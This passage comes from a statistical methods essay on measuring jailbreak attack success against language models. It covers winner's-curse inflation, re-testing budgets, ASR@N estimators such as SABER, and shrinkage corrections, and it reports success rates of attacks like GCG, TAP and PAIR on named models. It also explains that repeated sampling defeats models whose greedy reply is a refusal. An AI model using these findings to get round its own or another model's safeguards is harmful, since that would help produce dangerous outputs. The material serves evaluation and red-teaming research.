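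In a simulation with identical candidates and 500 items, the best score was 1.5 points too high for three candidates and 4.0 points too high for 50, while SIREN's error was never more than 0.3 points. When one system had 50 candidates and an equally good rival had three, comparing their best scores put the first system ahead 94% of the time. Similarly, if two attack methods had equally good templates but one team had tried many more of them, that team's method would look better.

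A red team that uses SIREN should choose τ with care. If one template works on 33% of goals and the rest on 10%, τ = 1 gives the strong one only 1.26 times the weight of each of the others, so the estimate would describe an attacker who picks templates almost at random. With τ = 0.1, the value used in the simulations, the ratio is about ten to one. Small sets of goals also limit the precision of any such method. In simulations with 100 items, the intervals were reliable but 13 to 19 points wide. SIREN describes only the shortlist from one finished search, so the team would have to repeat the search to learn what it would achieve on other runs.

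Some teams reuse the same held-out goals many times, for example after each change to an attack. Each time, the team learns something about those goals, and it gradually fits its attacks to them. *The reusable holdout*, a 2015 paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a way to slow this down. The team submits each candidate attack to a program and sees only what the program returns. The program compares the attack's success rate on the development goals with its rate on the held-out goals. If the two roughly agree, the program returns the development rate, so the team learns almost nothing new about the held-out goals. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out rate with random noise added, and it allows only a limited number of such answers.

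Adding noise protects large held-out sets best. With only 100 goals, the success rate is already imprecise, and the noise makes it more so. For most red teams, it is probably better to keep some goals unused until the final test and write new ones afterward.

### Dividing a budget between search and re-test

Re-testing uses draws that could have gone to the search, but this weakens the search surprisingly little. Suppose a team has 1,000 draws, takes candidates from the Beta(1,9) pool, and tries each one five times before re-testing only the winner.

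| Search | Re-test | Winner's average true rate | Margin of error in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 candidates | none | 31.5% | no re-test |
| 180 candidates | 100 draws | 31.2% | 9 points |
| 160 candidates | 200 draws | 30.8% | 6 points |
| 100 candidates | 500 draws | 29.2% | 4 points |

A re-test of 100 draws weakens the winning attack by only 0.3 points on average, and it replaces a score that is more than 40 points too high with an unbiased estimate. Even using half of the budget for the re-test reduces attack strength by only about 2 points. The exact figures depend on the pool, but the pattern is probably common because the last few candidates in a long search seldom change the result much.

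A team that cares more about finding a strong attack can add a screening stage. If it tries 200 candidates five times each and then tries the top 20 another 20 times each, it uses 1,400 draws. The candidate with the most successes over both stages has an average true rate of about 41%, compared with 31% for the top candidate after the first stage alone. Trying all 200 candidates 20 times each would find an attack of about the same strength but use 4,000 draws. Genetic studies with several stages save money in the same way.

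However, the screening stage can't replace a re-test, because the candidate it selects succeeds on about 54% of its 25 draws, still 13 points above its true rate. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) explains that multistage designs make genetic discoveries cheaper, but an effect that survives every stage still tends to be exaggerated, so researchers need an independent sample to measure it. The red team likewise needs about 100 new draws, taken only after it has made its last choice.

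## Estimating success within N attempts

A re-test measures how often one frozen prompt works. To estimate ASR@N, the share of goals on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, a team has to measure the whole attack procedure. The obvious way is to make N attempts at every goal and count the goals with at least one success. That count is right on average, but a single run can be too high or too low by chance. If each of 100 goals has a 10% chance of success per attempt, the true ASR@5 is 41%, and one run has a standard error of about 5 points. A team that makes several runs and reports the best one inflates its estimate again through the winner's curse.

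### Using all the stored draws

It is better to make more than N attempts per goal and use them all. Suppose a team has stored M independent draws for a goal, of which k are successes. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. There are C(M, N) ways to choose N of the stored draws, and C(M − k, N) of these contain only failures. The chance that a random choice of N draws contains at least one success is therefore

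1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N).

If a goal has fewer than N failures, every choice of N attempts contains a success, so the goal's value is 1. The average of these values over all goals is the estimate of ASR@N.

If 2 of a goal's 10 draws succeed and N = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three draws, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimated chance of success within three attempts is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%. In the example with 100 goals, storing 50 draws per goal instead of 5 cuts the standard error of ASR@5 from about 5 percentage points to 1.4.

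*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) proposed this formula for coding problems, where a model solves a problem if any of its programs passes the tests. Any N of the stored draws have the same chance of all failing as N fresh ones, (1 − p)^N, where p is the true success probability. The formula averages over every possible choice of N stored draws, so it is unbiased.

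It is tempting to estimate p as k/M and put that into 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 2 successes in 10 draws this gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Chen and colleagues show that this plug-in estimate is consistently too low, and a case with M = N = 2 shows why. If p is 50%, the true chance of a success in two attempts is 75%. The two stored draws produce the following:

| Successes in 2 draws | Probability | Plug-in estimate | Finite-sample formula |
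|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 75% |

The curve 1 − (1 − p)^N flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. This biases the plug-in estimate downward, and the bias can be severe when N is much larger than M. If attacks on a goal succeed 1% of the time, at least one of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. But 100 sampled attempts contain no success 37% of the time, and the plug-in estimate is then zero for any N. The estimate therefore averages 63%, although the true probability is nearly 100%.

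The finite-sample formula needs at least N draws for every goal, and the team has to fix M in advance. If the team stops at the first success, k can never exceed 1 and the formula doesn't apply. To get a confidence interval that covers new goals of the same kind, the team can resample whole goals, keeping each goal's k and M together. Resampling the draws within a goal with replacement would bring back some of the downward bias, because a goal with one success in 100 draws would show no successes in 37% of the resamples.

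### Predicting beyond the stored draws

Measuring ASR@1000 directly takes at least 1,000 draws per goal. A common shortcut is to measure the success rate for small N, fit a straight line on logarithmic scales and extend it to larger N. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this often predicts badly. The fitted points all come from the same draws, so they aren't independent, and they differ in precision. The straight-line pattern also may not appear until N is large. If most goals take few attempts and a few take many, measurements at small N mainly reflect the easy ones.

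SABER, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, instead models how the success probability varies from goal to goal. It assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, the same family as in the earlier example of 200 unequal attacks, except that it now describes goals rather than candidates. For any choice of α and β, the probability of seeing k successes in M draws on a goal is proportional to

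B(k + α, M − k + β) / B(α, β),

where B(a, b) is the integral of p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) from 0 to 1. A program multiplies these probabilities over all goals and searches for the α and β that make the product largest. This is the maximum-likelihood fit. It treats a goal with no successes as one that is probably hard, whereas the plug-in estimate treats it as impossible.

Averaging (1 − p)^N over the fitted distribution gives the share of goals that survive N attempts. For large N it is approximately

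1 − ASR@N ≈ c × N^(−α),

where c = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Ten times as many attempts multiply the surviving share by 10^(−α). A small α means that many goals have success probabilities close to zero, so ASR@N grows slowly. (One passage in the paper has this backwards and associates a small α with rapid growth.)

This explains why random variations of the request, which were less successful than ADV-LLM on one attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, had overtaken it by the fifteenth. With one of the judges, the fitted distributions imply an average success rate per attempt of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the random variations. But α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random variations, so making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of goals not yet achieved to 69% of its previous value for ADV-LLM and to 43% for the random variations.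 By 1,000 attempts, the measured success rates were 75% for ADV-LLM and 93% for the random variations.

Feng and colleagues prefer an anchored version of the estimator, which takes only α from the fit and starts from the success rate measured at M draws:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@M) × (M/N)^α.

If ASR@100 is 80% and α is 0.4, the surviving share falls from 20% to 20% × 0.1^0.4, or 8%, so the predicted ASR@1000 is 92%. Because the estimate starts from a measured rate, it depends less on how well the Beta distribution fits.

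To test the method, they ran three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with 159 harmful requests and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000, then predicted it from a random 100 of them. Over the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the mean error was 1.66 percentage points for the anchored estimator and 12.04 for the plug-in estimate. The results with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge were as follows:

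| Attack and target model | Measured ASR@1000 | Plug-in estimate | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.2% | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Random variations, GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Random variations, Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 98.4% | 90.3% | 97.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 92.7% | 73.3% | 90.6% |

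The plug-in estimate is an easy baseline to beat because it is known to be too low. (In another comparison in the paper, with the same numbers of draws and attempts, its error was 9.4 points.) Kazdan and colleagues tested the same basic idea against harder baselines. Their beta-binomial fit predicted success rates at least as well as the straight-line method and an older way of fitting Beta distributions, for every model and budget they tried.

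For a fixed number of draws, it is usually better to have many goals than many draws per goal. In a simulation with 10,000 draws, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 draws on each of 1,000 goals. Kazdan and colleagues also allocate more draws to the goals that look hardest, because those goals' success rates need to be known more precisely. An attack that succeeds on 25% or 75% of draws is practically certain to succeed at least once in 100 attempts, but the chance is very different for rates of 1% and 0.01%. This allocation helped in simulations, but Kazdan and colleagues couldn't isolate its benefit on their real datasets.

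### When extrapolation fails

SABER's formula approaches 100% as N grows, because a Beta distribution gives no goal a success probability of exactly zero. But some goals may be impossible, for example because a filter blocks every reply. If 15% of the goals are impossible, ASR@N can never exceed 85%, so the prediction of 92% in the example above must be wrong. Feng and colleagues describe an extended model with a separate share of unbreakable goals. However, the data may not be enough to estimate that share, because 100 failures in a row are almost as likely when the true rate is one in 10,000 as when it is zero.

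In their test, however, SABER's prediction was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. The Beta distribution fit poorly in three combinations, partly because too many goals succeeded almost always or almost never. The mean error in those three was 2.9 points, compared with 1.2 in the other nine. The largest error, 6 points, was also in one of the three, although Feng and colleagues consider the method robust to a poor fit. A team should therefore check the fit before relying on the prediction.

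The test covered a tenfold extrapolation, from 100 draws to 1,000 attempts, on two fairly weak models. It provides little evidence about predicting ASR@100,000 from the same 100 draws, because that prediction would depend almost entirely on goals that had not yet produced a success. The fitted α is also specific to one set of goals, one attack and one judge, and the judge's false positives add up as N grows. Both methods assume that every attempt at a goal has the same chance of success and doesn't depend on earlier attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that adapt to the model's previous replies.

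### One reply per goal

While reporting a lucky run overstates an attack's success, many evaluations understate it by taking only the target model's most probable reply to the final prompt (the greedy reply) and treating a refusal as evidence that the attack failed. A model whose greedy reply is a refusal can still give harmful answers to some repeats of the prompt at an ordinary temperature.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, measured how much this matters. They ran five attacks on four open models with 100 harmful requests. They stored the prompts that each attack produced along the way and sampled many replies to each one, usually at temperature 0.7, so they could later compare different numbers of replies without running the attack again. These are the results for the GCG attack:

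| Target model | ASR@1 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 6% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B with a defense called Circuit Breakers | 3% | 12% |

ASR@50 was higher than ASR@1 in all 20 combinations of attack and model, by between 2 and 48 percentage points. Judging errors don't explain the gap. After Beyer and colleagues labeled 400 apparent successes by hand and corrected for false positives, GCG on Llama 3.1 8B still had an ASR@1 of 25% and an ASR@50 of 62%.

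Across the experiments, attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time with greedy replies and 14.1% with single random replies, a difference that could be due to chance. The greedy success rate can therefore be a reasonable estimate of ASR@1, but it is a mistake to use it as evidence about an attacker who can try again.

Beyer and colleagues found that Gemma looked safer than Llama 3.1 with one reply and less safe with 50. The differences are only 7 and 8 points on 100 requests, so this reversal is suggestive at best. They also report that attacks with more sampling gained up to 37 points for the same amount of compute. That figure is the largest of many comparisons, so luck probably inflated it somewhat, but the general pattern is clear.

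### Repeats of a deterministic reply

Resending a fixed prompt at temperature zero doesn't solve the problem, because the model gives practically the same reply each time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this mistake in their own experiments. One of their attacks sent an unchanging prompt at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so the 100 stored draws per goal were really one attempt repeated with small variations. Reading the replies didn't reveal the error, because they had all come from the model. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the experiments.

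The finite-sample formula's output doesn't show when this happens. The formula correctly calculates the chance that a random selection of N stored draws contains a success, but this no longer equals the chance that an attacker succeeds within N real attempts. Suppose the fixed reply is harmful for 20 of 100 goals, and each of the other 80 would succeed on 5% of draws at an ordinary temperature. The formula gives an ASR of 20% for every N, while the true ASR@100 at the ordinary temperature is above 99%.

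As a check, Zhang and colleagues recommend counting the distinct replies to each goal, dividing by N and reporting the median over all goals. In the main experiments after the correction, the median was between 0.97 and 1. A low value is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an error, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time. A high value doesn't prove independence either, because a hundred refusals can all be worded differently and still follow from the same few opening words.

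### Adaptive searches

An adaptive search uses the target model's replies to write its next prompt, so its rounds aren't interchangeable. A team can't estimate ASR@10 by putting 50 rounds into the finite-sample formula, because the formula would mix early and late rounds, and an attacker can't reach round 40 without going through the first 39.

The team repeats the whole search several times on each goal, keeping no prompts or notes from earlier runs, and records the attempt at which each run first succeeds. The share of runs that succeed by attempt N, averaged over the goals, is an unbiased estimate of the search's ASR@N. Stopping each run at its first success doesn't bias this estimate. If the search carries lessons from one goal to the next, each repetition has to start fresh and cover the entire set of goals.

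The finite-sample formula is useful again if the attacker can also restart the search, with M now counting complete searches. If 3 of 10 searches succeed within 20 attempts each, one search has an estimated 30% chance of success. The estimated chance that at least one of two searches succeeds, using up to 40 attempts in total, is 1 − C(7, 2)/C(10, 2) = 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

More rounds also mean more attempts, so ASR@N can rise even if the prompts never improve. To separate improvement from the effect of extra attempts, the team can compare the search with the same number of independent first attempts. For this comparison, the team generates many opening prompts without feedback, sends each one once, and calculates ASR@N from the results.

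Suppose 8 of 100 first tries at a goal succeed, and an adaptive search succeeds within ten attempts in 55% of its runs. The finite-sample formula gives a 58% chance of at least one success in ten independent first tries, so there is no sign that the feedback helped the search. This comparison is fair only if both attempt counts include every reply the attack takes from the target model, even those it uses only for guidance.

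In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers found that independent repeats of the first try succeeded more often than their adaptive search, even though they estimated the repeats' success rate with the plug-in estimate, which tends to be too low. Beyer and colleagues tested more directly whether optimization improved the prompts, by sampling the same number of replies (50) to the prompts from each step. Of the five attacks, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts than they had started with. On two of the models, though, AutoDAN's handwritten opening prompts already worked so well that there was little room for improvement.

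Recent studies still leave out this comparison. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. TAP, with up to three rounds, succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewording succeeded on 3.0%, 0.4% and 7.6%, respectively. Franco concludes that adaptive attacks account for most of the remaining weakness, but TAP also had several attempts per request, while the rewording had only one. Most successes came within one or two refinement steps, either because feedback helps quickly or because a few extra draws were enough. Repeatedly sending only TAP's opening prompts, with the same number of queries as the full search, would help distinguish these explanations.

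## Shrinking scores when re-tests are scarce

A team can't always re-test its attacks. Long agent tasks may cost too much to repeat, or the developer may have withdrawn the model version the team attacked. The team then has only its search log. *Shrinkage* uses the whole log to correct each score. It pulls every candidate's score toward the group average, and pulls harder when the score is based on fewer draws.

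### Batting averages

The standard example comes from baseball, where a player's batting average is the share of his at-bats that end in a hit. In the 1970s, the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris took 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and tried to predict their averages for the rest of it. According to Swarthmore College, which hosts the data, they chose the group to include Roberto Clemente, whom they presumed to be an outlier.

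The obvious prediction is that each player will go on as he began. But a player who truly hits .265, the average of the group, will often be 66 points (.066) above or below that after only 45 at-bats, so much of the early spread is luck. The James–Stein estimator, which Charles Stein and his student Willard James published in 1961, estimates how much:

estimate = group average + B × (player's average − group average), with B = 1 − (N − 3) × σ² / S.

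N is the number of players, σ² is the variance in one player's average due to luck alone, and S is the sum of the players' squared distances from the group average. If luck explains all of the spread, B is close to zero and every player's estimate is roughly the group average. B is close to 1 when the players differ by far more than luck would produce, and their averages then hardly move. Here B is about 0.21, so each player's estimate keeps only about a fifth of his original distance from the group average.

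| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunk estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .222 |
| Santo | .244 | .261 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .242 | .200 |

The total squared error of the shrunk estimates for all 18 players was 28% of that of the early averages, according to the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution of the true values. This method is called *empirical Bayes* because it works the same way but estimates the prior from the data.

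Clemente's estimate was too low, and this matters for red teams because they care most about the best candidate. James and Stein proved that shrinkage lowers the expected total error whatever the true values are, if the errors are normal and there are at least four cases. They proved nothing about any single case. The chapter simulates ten cases, nine fairly close together and one far above. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 10.1 to 8.1 but nearly doubled the error for the outlier. One compromise is to limit how far any estimate can move. With a limit of one standard deviation of luck, Clemente's estimate is .334, and the group loses only about a tenth of the gain in accuracy.

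### The formula for attacks

Suppose the true success rates in a pool of candidates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution. The share of candidates with a true rate near p is then proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). A candidate with true rate p gets k successes in n draws with a probability proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Multiplying the two gives the distribution of true rates among candidates with that score:

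p^(a + k − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1),

which is again a Beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. Its mean is the shrunk estimate,

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The prior therefore counts as a + b extra draws, of which a succeeded. In the example with 200 unequal attacks, the Beta(1,9) prior adds ten draws with one success. A winner with 4 successes out of 5 gets an estimate of 5/15, or 33%. The middle 95% of the resulting Beta(5,10) distribution runs from about 13% to 58%.

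A flat prior, Beta(1,1), is a strong assumption, though people often choose it to avoid assuming anything. It treats all true rates from 0 to 1 as equally common, which implies that half of all the prompts a team tries will work more than half the time. It adds only two draws, one of them a success, so the same winner gets 5/7, or 71%. Over many searches of the Beta(1,9) pool, the flat prior puts the winner's rate at 67% on average, while the winner's true rate averages 31%.

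The team has to estimate a and b from all of its candidates, including the failures. Suppose its log of 200 candidates looks like this:

| Successes in 5 draws | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 129 | 49 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

There are 100 successes in 1,000 draws, so the average rate is 10%. If every candidate had that true rate, the number of successes per candidate would have a variance of 5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45. The actual variance is 0.62. Dividing the actual variance by the one expected from luck gives R = 1.38, and

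a + b = (n − 1)/(R − 1) − 1 = 4/0.378 − 1, or about 9.6.

Since a/(a + b) must equal the average rate of 10%, a is about 0.96 and b about 8.6, close to the true Beta(1,9). The estimate for the candidate with 4 successes is then 34%. Maximum-likelihood fitting, which SABER applies to goals, can also estimate a and b, and it handles candidates with unequal numbers of draws.

Even with 200 candidates, the fit is rough. Ordinary sampling error could instead put a + b at 7, which gives an estimate of 39% for the winner, or at 17, which gives 26%. The range of 13% to 58% leaves out this uncertainty, and including it would make the range wider. In the baseball data, which cover only 18 players, the chapter's formula for this correction makes the interval for a player as far above average as Clemente about 1.6 times as long.

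### Does it matter how many candidates the team tried?

The shrinkage formula has no term for the number of candidates, and it needs none if the true rates are independent draws from a known distribution. The winner's score tends to be more inflated when it has beaten 1,000 rivals than when it has beaten ten, because more rivals make a high winning score more likely. But they don't change the expected true rate of a candidate with a given score. If the distribution is Beta(1,9), candidates with 4 successes out of 5 work a third of the time on average. The other candidates' scores are no evidence about this candidate's true rate, so the estimate is the same whether it came first among ten or among 1,000.

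Philip Dawid pointed this out in 1994 as an apparent paradox of Bayesian statistics, and Senn (2008) tested it by simulation in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*. He drew true effects for ten drugs from a normal distribution with variance 1 and added measurement noise with variance 4. He picked one drug at random in each of 500 runs, and the drug with the highest measured effect in each of another 500. In theory, the true effect is on average one fifth of the measured effect in both groups. The simulated slopes were 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners.

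For the same reason, the estimate doesn't depend on how the team decided when to stop drawing. A prompt that succeeded on its only draw gets an estimate of 18% in the Beta(1,9) pool, whether the team had planned one draw or stopped because of the success.

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove a related result for studies that readers notice only if the effect is statistically significant. The stricter the filter, the more the ordinary estimate exaggerates the size of the effect. The bias of the shrunk estimate, by contrast, vanishes as the filter gets stricter. People usually describe shrinkage as accepting some bias in exchange for less variance, but van Zwet and Cator argue that anyone who looks only at the interesting results needs it to reduce bias.

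Shrinkage is correct on average over all prompts with the same score, but it underrates the strong ones among them. A prompt with a true success rate of 50% averages 2.5 successes in five draws, so with the Beta(1,9) prior its estimate averages 3.5/15, or 23%. Van Zwet and Cator stress that the estimates depend on a correct prior. In red teaming there are at least three common ways to get the prior wrong.

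### Logs that keep only successes

Many attack tools save the prompts that worked and delete the rest. Suppose the team with the log above had kept only candidates with at least 3 successes. Six would remain, with 19 successes in 30 draws, or 63%. Their scores differ by less than luck alone would produce, so fitting a Beta distribution would show no real differences and give each an estimate of 63%, even though their true rates average about 28%.

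Published medical research has the same gap. Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from the Medline database and found a striking shortage of non-significant ones. A prior fitted to those results would greatly overstate how common large effects are. They therefore collected 732 results from 51 articles in which researchers had tested every factor they thought might matter and reported the tests before discarding any. In that sample, small effects were the most common.

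The best remedy is to log the score of every candidate, though the text of failed prompts isn't needed for the fit. If only the cutoff and the number of candidates below it are known, the team can still fit by maximum likelihood, treating each missing candidate as having scored 2 or less. Without that number, the team would have to infer the failures from the distribution of the successful scores, and six successes are far too few for that.

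### Later generations

A search that rewrites its best prompts should produce better candidates over time, so one distribution can't describe the whole log. In the earlier case, a team tries 200 candidates from the Beta(1,9) pool, picks a winner that works a third of the time, and makes 200 rewrites that each work as often as the winner. The highest-scoring rewrite usually succeeds on all five draws.

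If the team fits one Beta distribution to all 400 candidates, the difference between the two generations looks like a wide spread among individual prompts. The fitted distribution is roughly Beta(1.9, 6.7), and a rewrite with 5 successes out of 5 gets an estimate of about 50%. If the team fits the generations separately, it finds little or no spread among the rewrites, and the estimate for the best one is close to the correct 33%. Pooling can also make estimates too low when later prompts really are better, because a prior based mostly on early prompts pulls the later estimates down too far.

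Separate fits work badly when each generation has only 10 or 20 candidates. One alternative is to shrink each score toward a trend. The textbook chapter does this for 157 volunteers whose kidney function tended to decline with age, shrinking each volunteer's score toward the value predicted for that age rather than the overall average. A red team can do the same with the generation number in place of age. Another alternative is a *hierarchical model*, which gives each generation its own average and treats these averages as draws from a higher-level distribution. The estimates for a large generation then depend mostly on its own scores, while those for a small generation depend more on the other generations' scores.

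### Related candidates

The argument that rival prompts don't matter also assumes that the prompts are unrelated. Suppose one prompt scores 4 out of 5 and belongs to a family of ten near-copies with the same true success rate. If the other nine succeeded on 5 of their 45 draws, the team has seen 9 successes in 50 draws from what is effectively one attack. With the Beta(1,9) prior for families, the estimate is (1 + 9)/(10 + 50), or 17%, half the estimate for an unrelated prompt with the same score. If the other nine succeeded on 25 of their draws, the estimate is 50%.

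The members of a real family are neither identical nor unrelated. Senn models this with drugs that chemists derive from one promising compound. Each family has its own average effect, and its members vary around it. When he repeated his simulation with such families, the same measured effect no longer implied the same true effect for a winner as for a drug picked at random. A hierarchical model solves this by taking the relatives' scores into account, after which it again makes no difference whether the team chose the drug for its high score. Senn (2013) notes in a later blog post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, that this use of the relatives' scores partly restores the common intuition that the best of many needs more correction than one chosen in advance.

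But the result depends on how similar the relatives are, which is hard to estimate from a single family. In one of Senn's examples, the best drug has a measured effect of 3 and its relatives average 1. For a family of 100, the best estimate of the drug's true effect ranges from about 1.0 to 2.2, depending on how much of the variation the analyst assumes is within the family. Senn calls this dependence on the prior disturbing. A red team with 20 families of ten prompts can estimate the similarity from its log, but a team that made 200 variations of one template mostly has to guess.

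### Shrinkage in genetics

Most genetic variants have practically no effect on a given trait, so many shrinkage methods in genetics use a prior with two components. In one common version, a share π of the variants has an effect of exactly zero, and the effects of the rest follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². If a study measures an effect b with standard error e, the shrunk estimate is

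(probability that the effect is real, given b) × τ²/(τ² + e²) × b.

The probability that an effect is real depends on how well one component predicts b compared with the other. Suppose 5% of variants have real effects and τ is three times the standard error. A measured effect of 3 standard errors then has a 49% chance of being real, and its estimate shrinks to 1.3 standard errors. An effect of 6 standard errors is almost certainly real, and its estimate shrinks only to 5.4.

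A second component would also help with attacks like Clemente, which are much stronger than the rest of the pool. Suppose ten of 200 candidates work half the time and the other 190 work 10% of the time. For a prompt that scores 4 out of 5, a single Beta distribution with the same mean and spread gives an estimated success rate of 31%. A two-group model gives the prompt a 95% chance of belonging to the strong group, which leads to the correct estimate of 48%. However, a small log may not contain enough strong candidates to reveal two groups.

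Xu, Craiu and Sun developed a Bayesian method for researchers who have only the published effect of one variant. Their prior is also a mixture, in which the effect is either zero or equally likely to be anywhere up to a fixed maximum. Since there are no other variants to learn from, the researcher has to choose how skeptical to be. One version of the prior makes a real effect likely, another makes it unlikely, and the method can average the two. It also adjusts for the variant having passed a significance threshold. In simulations, its estimates varied less than those of a conditional likelihood method, which makes the same adjustment without a prior. Its estimates were also more accurate when the original study had little chance of detecting the effect.

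They also prove that when researchers estimate an effect only if it is significant, no formula applied to the same data can be unbiased for every true effect. For example, if a red team tries each prompt once and keeps those that succeed, every kept prompt has the same record of one success in one draw. Any formula must therefore give them all the same estimate, which can't be right both for prompts that work 10% of the time and for prompts that work 90%. With a prior, the formula can give the best single estimate for the pool as a whole, but only new draws can show which prompts work more often.

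Tweedie's formula avoids choosing a shape for the prior. Herbert Robbins first reported it in 1956, and Efron examined it as a remedy for the winner's curse in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). It applies to scores z with normal errors, measured in standard errors:

average true value, given z = z + (slope of log f at z),

where f(z) is the distribution of all the observed scores. Above the peak of the distribution, higher scores are rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2, half of the variance is luck. The slope of log f is then −z/2, and the formula halves every score, just as James–Stein shrinkage would on average.

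Tweedie's formula only requires the analyst to fit a smooth curve to the histogram of scores, without estimating the distribution of true values. But the curve is least certain in the upper tail, where the top-scoring candidates are. Scores based on five draws can take only six values and are far from normally distributed, so the Beta formula suits them better. Tweedie's formula makes more sense for a team that has scored hundreds of candidates on 50 or more draws each.

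### Which corrections work on real data

*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, by Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), compares ten corrections. For each of three traits, Forde and colleagues randomly split about 333,000 people from the UK Biobank health database into two halves. They corrected the significant effects from one half, compared them with the effects in the other half, and swapped the halves. The table gives the estimated mean squared error as a percentage of the error with no correction, so figures above 100% mean the correction increased the estimated error.

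| Correction | Body mass index | Body mass index, swapped | Height | Height, swapped | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood | 166% | 70% | 250% | 147% | 141% |
| Tweedie's formula | 55% | 39% | 77% | 71% | 367% |
| Bootstrap | 51% | 39% | 78% | 72% | 306% |
| FIQT | 60% | 38% | 81% | 72% | 373% |

The conditional likelihood row averages two versions of that method, which handles each variant separately. The other three methods use all the variants. The bootstrap treats the measured effects as true, adds new noise, and calculates how far the highest-ranked effects then exceed their starting values. *A simple yet accurate correction for winner's curse* (Bigdeli, Lee and colleagues, 2016) proposed FIQT, which adjusts each p-value for the number of tests and converts it back into an effect. These three methods work quite differently but performed about equally well on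 height and body mass index. Using all the results seems to matter more than which of the three the analyst picks.

All four failed on the diabetes data, where only 31 variants were significant. Neighboring variants tend to be inherited together, so the 31 amounted to two or so independent findings. By chance, most of the effects were larger in the second half, so shrinking them moved them the wrong way. With the halves swapped, the bootstrap and FIQT did well, but that result also rested on very few independent findings. Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent significant findings before relying on the methods that use all the variants. That number comes from genetics and may not carry over exactly, but a red team whose few winners are all rewrites of one prompt has a similar shortage of independent findings.

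Palmer and Pe'er got good results from a conditional likelihood method. They had to correct each variant separately because some of the papers reported only one, which is too few to estimate a distribution. In the 39 papers with adequate reporting, the corrected effects predicted the number of replications almost exactly. They were also better than the original effects at predicting which variants would replicate, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

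The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Palmer and Pe'er tested whether the corrected effects predict replications, and errors in individual effects can cancel out in a total. Forde and colleagues measured the squared error of each effect, so errors can't cancel out. They found that conditional likelihood tends to correct too much, especially for effects just above the significance threshold. A correction may therefore predict well enough how many attacks on a shortlist will still work, but be a poor guide to any one of them.

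### When to re-test anyway

Shrinkage works best for deciding what to do next. It can rank candidates that had different numbers of draws, which raw scores do badly. For example, a prompt with 1 success in 1 draw has a raw score of 100%, and a prompt with 12 successes in 30 has 40%. With the Beta(1,9) prior, the first gets 18% and the second gets 13/40, or 33%, which reverses their order. Shrinkage also gives a realistic rate for planning the size of a re-test. If a team has a complete log of many unrelated candidates and can't get more draws, the shrunk estimate with its range is a far better number to publish than the search score.

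If every candidate has five draws, the team can check the prior without making new ones. It hides one draw from each candidate, fits the distribution to the other four, and compares the predictions with the hidden results. With a Beta(1,9) prior, candidates with 2 successes in four draws should succeed on the hidden draw 3/14 of the time, or 21%. If they succeed much more or less often, the prior is wrong. The check provides little evidence about the very top scores because so few candidates reach them.

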